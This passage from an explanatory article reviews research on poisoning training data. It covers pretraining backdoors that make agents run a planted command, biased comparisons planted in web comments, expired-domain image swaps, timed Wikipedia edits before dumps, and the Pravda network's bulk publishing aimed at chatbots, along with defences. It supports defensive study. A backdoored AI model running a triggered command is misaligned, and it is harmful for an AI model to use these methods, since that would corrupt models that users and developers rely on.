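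*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* offers this as a possible explanation but does not test it directly. The greater variety of the prose poison may also have contributed. The prose design combined each topic with 50 document styles and the dialogue design used 20, which allowed up to 500,000 combinations for prose and 200,000 for dialogue. A rule may be easier for a model to apply in new settings if the training examples were more varied. Dialogues can also survive post-training in some cases, since Zhang and colleagues used them for all of their attacks and some of those attacks persisted.

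In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens. However, they composed the poisoned text with an optimisation procedure, which takes more expertise than writing ordinary articles.

### Comparing the amounts

At a rate of 0.1%, 100 billion tokens of training data include 100 million planted tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in Souly's experiment. The agentic study also tested much lower rates, including 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. Its documents were about 200 tokens each, compared with an average of 1,680 in Souly's.

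| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 | 420,000 | Gibberish at every model size, before post-training |
| *Agentic Backdoors*, smallest amount | 250 | 50,000 | No success in any of five runs |
| *Agentic Backdoors*, 0.0005% | 2,500 | 500,000 | Command on 1.4% of requests over 32 tries (4 billion parameters, rare string) |
| *Agentic Backdoors*, 0.1% | about 500,000 | 100 million | Command on 10.5% (rare string) or 92.7% (ordinary path) of requests over 32 tries (4 billion parameters) |

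The failure with 250 documents is consistent with Souly's result, because those documents contained about an eighth as much text and had to teach a precise command that would survive post-training. The run with 2,500 documents, a closer match in tokens, left a faint backdoor that appeared in about seven of every 10,000 single attempts. This was one training run, and another with twenty times as much poison scored slightly lower over 32 tries, at 0.8%, which the researchers attributed to noise.

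An enthusiast might be able to plant gibberish in a base model with a few hundred pages. On the published evidence, planting a reliable malicious command in a finished agent takes far more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* also shows that most planted pages may never reach the corpus.

### Why a count and a share give different forecasts

An attack's success may depend on the number of planted documents or on their share of the training data, and the difference matters most for predictions about larger datasets. In the agentic study, 500,000 short documents made up 0.1% of the data. With 10 trillion tokens of training data, a hundred times as many as in the study, 500,000 documents would still be enough if the number decides success, but the attacker would need 50 million if the share does.

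The success of a backdoor plausibly depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, because ordinary pages don't contain the trigger. A page without "marmalade lighthouse" gives the model no evidence about what should follow that phrase, so adding another billion such pages would leave the association mostly intact. Training on clean data does weaken a backdoor, but it did so slowly in the Pythia experiments. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly harmful data, and the larger ones generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster.

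For a false claim planted without a trigger, the poisoner's share of the pages on that subject could matter more than the number of poisoned pages. A larger corpus will usually contain more pages with the tap's real history, which could weaken the effect of pages claiming that otters invented it. This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues tested planted beliefs at only one poisoning rate and one corpus size.

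Share is clearly the better measure of general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The results roughly fitted the formula

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and ε is the poisoned share of the tokens. C and a are numbers fitted to the results, and both changed with the size of the model and the stage of training. Someone who wanted to make a model worse at everything would have to keep up with the growth of the corpus.

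In fine-tuning, clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. With a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

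Clarke and colleagues explain this by contrast. If every example contains both the number task and the name Michael, the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that it must be the name. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, but neither that number nor their share of the data would have predicted the result alone. Because the attack also depends on clean examples, a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it in isolation could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

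In a few runs, the agentic study planted 50,000 documents with the rare string in the training data of models of three sizes, each trained on a different amount of clean data.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Success over 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

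The three results differ more than they should if only the number of planted documents mattered, but success doesn't fall steadily down the table, as it should if only their share of the training data mattered. Each row is a single run, and the repeated runs at 0.1% varied widely, so these results can't settle the question. Nobody has yet shown that a constant number of documents is enough to plant a command that survives post-training.

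### Beyond the tested models

Souly's largest corpus had 260 billion tokens and the agentic study's had 100 billion, while Olmo 3's pretraining mix has nearly 6 trillion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* predicts that production models will be at least as vulnerable as the models it tested, because attack success rose with model size. But its main experiments used the same data and the same amount of poison for every model. A commercial model has more parameters, but it also trains on far more clean data and goes through much longer post-training.

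The agentic study also had no midtraining stage. Midtraining on better text might weaken the poison's effect, or strengthen it if some of the poison scored well enough to be selected. The malicious command in the study was always the same string. An agent that inserted a different subtle flaw into each program it wrote would have to learn something more general, and nobody knows how many documents that would take.

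Neither study included a developer who was looking for the poison. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. But a developer who searched only for made-up chats would have missed the prose documents that worked best.

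## Commenters on other people's websites

If Common Crawl rarely visits the otter enthusiast's own site, the enthusiast can post comments on someone else's. A crawler that saves a popular article often saves the comments below it too. This is third-party content injection, which means adding content to a website through a feature its owner has opened to the public. The poster needs no server and often no account. A moderator who notices the comment will usually just delete it.

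The main study of this route is *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which Victoria Graf and four colleagues released in July 2026. They estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus, then trained models on the kind of text a commenter might plant.

### The chance of inclusion

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities:

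P(included) = P(injectable) × P(extracted) × P(kept)

The first is the chance that a crawled page lets outsiders post. The team detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. The second is the chance that a comment is still there after software has turned the page into plain text, which was 71.9%. The third is the chance that the page then passes Dolma 3's filters, which was 5.5%. The inclusion probability is therefore

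0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of crawled pages.

A separate count gives some support for the first factor. In 100 archive files from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, Graf's team found 372,883 pages with a comment platform, of which 84,429 let visitors post without an account. *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025) lists 100,000 such files and 2.16 billion pages for the whole crawl. A hundred files should therefore hold about 2.16 million pages, of which 3.9% would be open to anonymous comments.

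Filters remove most of the comments that are lost after posting, and revising the comments doesn't seem to help. The team had GPT-4.1 write comments that made false claims, defamed public figures or misstated which company had built a model. The team then ran each comment through the pipeline on a simulated page and gave GPT-4.1 the results so that it could revise. Survival did not improve significantly over successive revisions. This makes sense if the filters evaluate whole pages, since a comment is usually a small part of one.

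### Two ways to count 250 documents

Suppose the enthusiast wants 250 planted comments in the corpus, the number of documents that was enough to make Souly's models write gibberish. Dividing 250 by the inclusion probability gives about 190,000. But this is a number of crawled pages, and 96.6% of them have nowhere to post. The number of comments the enthusiast must actually write leaves out the first factor:

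250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

Both figures describe the same attack. Someone who checked 190,000 random pages would find about 6,300 that accepted comments, post on all of them, and end up with about 250 comments in the corpus. The larger figure helps estimate how much of the web is exposed, and the smaller one helps estimate the poster's work. Posting 6,300 comments would be tedious by hand but easy with the kind of software already used for comment spam.

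However, 250 comments contain much less text than Souly's 250 documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens. At 100 tokens per comment, an attacker would need 4,200 surviving comments to match that amount of text, and would have to post about 106,000. Souly's documents also contained long runs of random tokens, which a moderator would probably delete.

A comment has no effect unless a crawler fetches the page after the comment appears. This is fairly likely for pages that Common Crawl already knows, since about 64% of the addresses in its December crawl were ones it had visited before, according to Vaughan and Nagel's figures. If Dolma 3's near-duplicate step then finds both an old copy of the page and a newer one with the comment, it keeps the newer one.

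### Comments compared with Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the best-known place where outsiders can edit text that developers train on. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents, or 0.067%, in the pool from which Ettinger and colleagues drew Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The 0.13% figure for comments is about twice as large, but the two aren't directly comparable because the comment figure is a share of crawled pages and the Wikipedia figure is a share of the pool left after most crawled pages had been removed.

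If 0.13% held for all 252.6 billion documents that the Olmo 3 team took from Common Crawl, about 340 million would both accept comments and survive, or 3.4% of a pool the size of theirs. The true share is probably lower, because many of these documents would be copies of the same pages, but it could still be far above Wikipedia's share.

Either way, 0.13% is the share that commenters could reach, and one poster would fill very little of it. The December crawl would have had about 73 million pages that accepted comments, and 6,300 pages is fewer than one in 10,000 of those. A comment also adds only a few lines to a page that someone else wrote.

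### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertisements are not a workable alternative, because scripts usually load them in separate frames that crawlers cannot read. Even in the automated browser that Graf's team used, only 5.6% of advertising slots contained readable text, and advertisers had written none of it. About two thirds of the slots with text held topic links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest held stray code. The team did not study sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and puts directly on the page.

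A developer can also remove some of the poison in comments by having a language model rewrite the pages. Rewriting removes nearly all gibberish and most triggers but keeps about 65% of claims that one company or product is better than another, as the earlier figures on paraphrasing showed. With that loss, an attacker would need to post about 9,700 comments instead of 6,300 for 250 claims to survive. Rewriting also changes the form of the claims, and only 34.3% of the documents kept the question-and-answer format in which the team had planted the claim.

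### What the comments did to models

Graf's team used plain claims for its training experiment because they survived rewriting best. The planted text consisted of short exchanges in which someone asks which company is better and gets a one-sided answer favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often each model's answers favoured the promoted company, before and after supervised fine-tuning on instructions.

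Clean models preferred the favoured company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

| Model size | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
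| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The base models shifted strongly, and the larger ones shifted more at the lowest poisoning rate. Fine-tuning removed most of this shift. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. In those two models, using a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference after fine-tuning, so the remaining shift may be partly noise.

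These results come from exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant", which would look odd under a blog post and be easy to filter. The team also tried the same exchanges with "Q" and "A" labels and with no labels. At 1.3 billion parameters and the 0.1% rate, the shift after fine-tuning was 2.2 points with "Q" and "A" and −0.3 points without labels. The unlabelled version most resembles an ordinary comment, and it left no detectable bias in the largest model.

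In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, even the lowest rate, 0.001%, is 59 million tokens, or about 590,000 surviving comments of 100 tokens each. An attacker would have to post some 15 million comments for that many to survive. Anthropic criticises experiments with fixed percentages because they imply volumes of poison that would probably never exist. A smaller campaign might work as well if the number of planted comments matters more than their share, but Graf's experiment doesn't test that.

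### Why larger agents kept more poison

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the opposite trend, with larger models more likely to run the planted command after post-training. The most plausible explanation is that the command had a trigger that never appeared in the clean post-training data. A preference for Boeing has no trigger to protect it from fine-tuning, which teaches a model how to answer questions in general, including comparisons. A larger model may apply that lesson more widely.

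The form of the poison probably matters too. In the agentic study, documents that stated a rule in prose worked far better than sample dialogues, which Graf's planted exchanges resemble. This could explain why so little of the bias survived, but not why larger models kept less of it, because even the dialogues worked somewhat better on larger models in that study. An obvious next experiment is to plant the claim about Boeing in ordinary articles and see whether fine-tuning still removes it.

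Differences in measurement don't fully explain the contrast. Counting any success in 32 tries raises the agentic figures, but the single-try rate also rose with model size. The range of model sizes may matter more, since Graf's largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and the largest agent had 4 billion.

Zhang and colleagues' biased comparisons complicate this picture, because they had no trigger either but measurably survived post-training. Graf's team borrowed this design, but the effect nearly vanished. Zhang's poison covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. If all of them shared one model's budget of 0.1%, each had only about 0.001% of the tokens, so a larger dose per claim probably doesn't explain why Zhang's effect lasted.

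The length of training might matter. Zhang's team and the agentic team each used 100 billion tokens at every model size, which is a lot of text for a small model. The general damage that Halder and colleagues measured also depended on the stage of training, so comparisons between models trained for different lengths of time need care. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of poison with the same training and post-training at several model sizes, which would show whether the trigger makes the difference.

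### How far to trust the estimate

Graf's team posted only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, because posting on a real website could have harmed its users. The copies used default settings, which allowed anonymous comments. All three automated posting methods worked, and the text appeared in both the saved page and the extracted version. The test shows that this route is technically possible, but it didn't include the people and software that guard real comment sections.

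A spam filter that runs on a website's server leaves no trace in the saved page, so HalfLife counts even a well-defended site as injectable. If such filters and human moderators stopped nine comments in ten, the enthusiast would have to submit 63,000 comments to get the same 250 into the corpus. But a poster who picked pages that developers were likely to keep could get a larger share of comments into the corpus than one who picked pages at random.

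The estimate also applies to only one pipeline. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same filters on text from three extraction tools. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one tool, 61% passed with only one. Another developer's corpus could therefore include many pages that Dolma 3 leaves out, even if both started from the same crawl. Dolma 3's web text is also almost entirely English. Graf's team suggests that poison might reach a larger share of the text in languages that have less text online.

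### Keeping planted comments out

The most direct remedy is comment-aware extraction, which removes comments or filters them more strictly than the article. Some tools can already do part of this. According to its documentation, Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* has a setting for whether to treat comment sections as main content, and Trafilatura can leave out the comments below articles. These settings help only where the tool recognises a comment section. They also work poorly for forums, where users' posts are the main content and often the reason a developer wants the page.

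Provenance-aware filtering would instead select text by where it came from. A developer could give less weight to pages with forms that anyone can use without an account. This would affect only a few percent of pages. However, halving their chance of selection would just double the number of comments a poster needed, from 6,300 to 12,600. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also recommends trusted sources over anonymous web text, but warns that a filter must catch almost all the poison if a small amount is enough.

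Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and flagging those with new comments. This requires an earlier copy, which Common Crawl did not have for 783 million of the December pages. Most new comments are harmless, so a developer would still have to decide which ones to remove.

Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast visitors post, and use moderation tools that look for repetitive comments. WordPress accounted for 66,541 of the 84,429 pages that accepted comments without an account, so a change to its default settings could protect many of these pages. Comments that crawlers have already saved would stay in the archives.

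## Buyers of expired domains and editors of Wikipedia

Someone who plants comments has to guess which pages a developer will use, and most planted comments never reach a corpus. Some dataset makers remove the guesswork by publishing the web addresses they rely on or the dates when they copy a site. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains how an outsider could exploit this and how much it would cost.

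Earlier papers had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the damage. Carlini's team asked whether an attacker could actually insert poisoned data. They found that $60 would have bought control of a large enough share of several well-known datasets to be useful to an attacker, which made outside attackers a much more credible threat.

### Datasets made of links

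LAION-5B, a public dataset for training models that connect pictures with text, is a list of five billion image addresses, each with a caption. It does not include the pictures themselves, which would take up several hundred terabytes and can raise copyright and privacy problems when shared. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the curators collected the links.

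Website owners rent their domain names, and if they stop paying, someone else can register the name. Suppose a bathroom shop closes, and its photograph of a tap is in the dataset with the caption "chrome kitchen tap". The otter enthusiast could buy the shop's old domain and put a photograph of an otter at the same address. Everyone who downloaded the dataset after that would get an otter labelled "chrome kitchen tap".

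Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curators and the later downloaders see different things at the same address. The buyer can't change the captions or add links, because the published list fixes both. But the buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, since their image stays up for as long as they pay for the domain.

### What the domains cost

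The team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if the internet's address system had no record of it either time, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale.

| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
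| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | not given |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
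| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

A buyer who started with the domains that offered the most images per dollar could control at least 0.01% of any of these datasets for less than $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, which gave domains collected early on time to lapse.

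### Counting downloads without poisoning them

The attack affects only people who download the pictures after an attacker buys the domain. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini's team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests for a year, starting in August 2022.

The team's domains received about 15 million requests each month, many from ordinary crawlers. The team therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the six domains, including at least one from each, and if those images made up at least half of the visitor's requests to the team's domains. By this count, a hostile owner could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number was probably higher, since the method could miss anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses.

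The researchers' server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so downloaders lost nothing they would have received if the domains had stayed lapsed. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody accepted.

They also searched for signs that someone had already done this, by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in CC3M, but its new owner was a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image. They found none in LAION-400M, although they could only examine a sample of the millions of domains there whose images had changed.

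### The effect of swapped pictures

The buyer cannot control the captions, but this turns out not to matter much. Carlini's team picked pictures on buyable domains whose captions contained a common word, such as "apple". In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 of these pictures with a single unrelated photograph. They did the same for nine other words, then trained a CLIP model, which matches pictures to descriptions. The model labeled six of the ten photographs with the word each had been paired with.

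A second set of swaps used captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe. These swaps were meant to make a safety filter, built on the same kind of model, block ten harmless pictures, and they worked on nine. Each target needed 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each of the two attacks would have cost no more than $1,000. These models learn from pairs of pictures and captions, so the results don't show how many documents it would take to poison a text model.

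### Publishing hashes

Split-view poisoning has a simple technical remedy. Curators can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, for every picture. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code, so a downloader can recalculate the hash and discard any picture that doesn't match.

The hash check would also reject many innocent pictures, because websites often resize or recompress their images, and each such change alters the hash. Carlini's team had the original files for CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would save many of these, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture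 that still matches.

After hearing from the researchers, maintainers published hashes for six of the ten datasets: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION sets. LAION-400M's maintainers made checking the hashes optional because, the researchers wrote, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that accounted for about three quarters of the requests to their domains. According to its documentation, img2dataset calculates a hash for every image by default, but users have to turn on the comparison with published hashes. The older datasets FaceScrub and PubFig also came with hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

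Reviewers for the security conference that published the paper in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked those protections. Both points seem right. The weakness is old, but fixing it in CC3M would mean losing two thirds of the original data, so developers have a reason to leave it unfixed.

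### Do lists of links still matter?

Split-view poisoning is a smaller threat to text corpora such as FineWeb and Dolma 3. These corpora draw on copies of web pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so someone who buys a domain today can't alter the copies saved in 2019.

A lapsed domain might still help with the next crawl. Common Crawl favours well-linked sites, and other sites may still link to the bathroom shop's old domain, so the enthusiast might get more plumbing advice crawled from it than from a new domain. Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

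Image datasets are still often distributed as lists of links. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4-FF, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes, and $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% to 0.02% of each. MMC4 and OBELISC mix images with text, which is useful for language models that accept images. In *AI Data Security* (May 2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from four countries called both of the paper's attacks "viable threats". They told curators to publish hashes and to download the linked data again periodically to check for changes.

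It is unclear how many developers still download these lists in 2026, because nobody seems to have repeated the count. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no changes to img2dataset's code between August 2024 and April 2025, but people can keep using a finished tool for years. A domain that lapses now poses little risk to a large company that saved the pictures long ago or runs its own crawler. The people most at risk are those who download everything afresh from an old list.

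### Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

Editors usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia within a few minutes. But developers generally train on dumps, which are complete copies of the encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule. A bad edit only has to survive until the software copies the article. Even if an editor undoes it ten minutes later, that dump will always contain the bad version. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

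In 2022, Wikimedia began a dump of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying took nearly a day, and the software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Researchers compared earlier dumps with the public record of edits and could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when the software would reach a given article.

To avoid harming Wikipedia's editors, the researchers studied 18 months of past edits instead of making their own. They used editors' comments to find edits that reversed earlier ones. About 32% of the reversed edits had lasted more than an hour.

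To estimate an attacker's success, the team imagined one bad edit to each article, made at a chosen time relative to the predicted copy. The share that would end up in the dump is

S = average over all articles of b × (1 − r)

Here b is 1 if the edit certainly came before the copy and 0 otherwise, and r is the chance that an editor reverses the edit before the latest possible time of the copy. Suppose the software copied the article on taps at an unknown time between 14:00 and 15:00. An edit at 14:10 counts as a failure, even though the copy may have happened at 14:50. An edit at 13:50 counts as a success only if it would have lasted until 15:00. With the best timing, S was 6.5%.

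### What the 6.5% means

The 6.5% figure is a success rate for single attempts, which is different from the share of Wikipedia that anyone could realistically poison. An attacker who wanted 250 bad edits in one dump would have to make about 3,850 edits (250 / 0.065) in roughly a day. Limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious accounts would probably stop most of them, but the estimate doesn't account for these defences. The NSA's guidance omits this caveat when it warns that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

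In other ways the estimate is too low. It assumes one attempt per article, while a persistent attacker could try again after each reversal. It is also based on edits that somebody reversed. If the enthusiast inserted a dull, plausible falsehood about the history of taps and nobody noticed, it would enter every later dump, and the edit would not need to be carefully timed.

Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and got success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The rate was higher than in English for 22 of them, mainly because a small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in languages with less other text.

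A poisoned dump would affect some models more than others. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but less than 0.1% of the documents used to train Olmo 3. Planted text that reaches the dump must also survive extraction and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* points out that Carlini's team did not follow the text through those steps.

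### Randomising or delaying the copy

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit them. Carlini's team put the average time to catch vandalism on the English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, a bad edit made at a random moment would have about a 10% chance (2.5 / 24) of being live when its article was copied. This assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit after someone removes it.

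The more thorough option is to copy everything, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By the team's figures, editors reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's wait would cut the vandalism in a dump to a fifth. The dump would come out a day late, which matters little for a training corpus, but somebody would have to decide which editors to trust. Neither method catches an edit that human readers see nothing wrong with.

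Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. In January 2026 the foundation stopped its mid-month dumps and began replacing some of the old files with new exports, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's public task *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). It apparently made these changes for other reasons. The file of current articles, probably the one most developers want, stayed on the old system. An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two, still on a date that anyone can look up.

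The new exports draw on a central table that Wikimedia updates every day. An hourly delay in the feed behind it is purely technical, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*, and the daily checks look for missing or mismatched edits rather than vandalism. The tickets describe no random ordering or waiting period for review. Nobody has measured whether this system makes frontrunning easier or harder.

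The new XML export files come with hashes, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes. A developer can use them to confirm that a download arrived intact, but this check would not detect a bad edit that was already in the file when Wikimedia calculated the hash.

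## State-linked publishers: the Pravda network

A state can publish far more than an individual can. The Pravda network ("pravda" is Russian for "truth") is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. It is the best-documented case of a suspected attempt to influence language models by publishing in bulk.

VIGINUM (2024), the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. The sites shared an address on a server in Russia and had the same page code and design. A second report, VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), put the total at 193 sites. They had begun with local news from Russia and Ukraine. The day after Russia's 2022 invasion they switched to the occupied territories, and later to Western countries that supported Ukraine. VIGINUM linked them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea,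 and the EU imposed sanctions on the company and its founder in 2025. The network carried on regardless, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). (DFRLab is the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.)

The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) gives a widely quoted estimate that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. The group counted 97 distinct sites, picked ten at random and scaled up from their average of 213 articles per site in 48 hours. The estimate is rough, because one Serbian-language site published over half of the articles in the sample. It is probably also too low, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

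The Pravda network's sites copy all their articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, and use software to translate them. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) lists content in Catalan, Basque and Welsh, and a site for Māori speakers in New Zealand.

### Who the sites are for

Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. The analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT. The American Sunlight Project found the sites unpleasant to use, with poor formatting, unreliable scrolling and no search function. It suspected that they were meant for crawlers, and used the term "LLM grooming" for publishing in bulk so that language models absorb the material in training or find it when they search. The group also suggested that the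 operators might simply want to saturate the internet, or might hope that people will believe a claim after seeing it on many seemingly separate sites.

There is some further evidence that the network is meant to influence language models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that the network also gives crawlers a sitemap that makes its pages easy to collect. DFRLab considers the intent to influence language models almost certain.

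Neither point is conclusive. Dougan's remark shows that propagandists had the idea, but not that TigerWeb built its sites to carry it out, and ordinary publishers use sitemaps too. The network also serves a more mundane purpose by carrying material from sanctioned Russian outlets to audiences they can no longer reach directly. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) add in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that someone targeting chatbots would do best to concentrate on subjects that other media ignore, whereas the Pravda sites copy everything. But copying takes little effort, so the operators wouldn't need to choose one purpose. Crawlers collect the pages regardless of the motive.

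### NewsGuard's audit and its critics

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which tested ten leading chatbots with 15 false claims that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. According to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, 33.55% of the 450 answers repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no real response. Seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

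Gizmodo also said that the network's 3.6 million articles were now part of the ten largest AI models, but the audit didn't show that. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", and a link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found it by searching.

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and its coding rules, and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. In April 2025 they ran their own test on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot 13 yes-or-no questions, five adapted from NewsGuard's, in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

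All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions that mainstream media had covered, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. On this view, few people would see a Pravda citation, because few ask such narrow questions.

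Data voids and grooming can both contribute, however. A network that publishes some 10,000 articles a day will be the only source on many questions, whether or not its operators planned it. The study also leaves most of the false answers unexplained. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 but never cited a Pravda site. It might have learned the claims in training, retrieved them from other websites, or tended to answer "yes".

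### The audits of 2026

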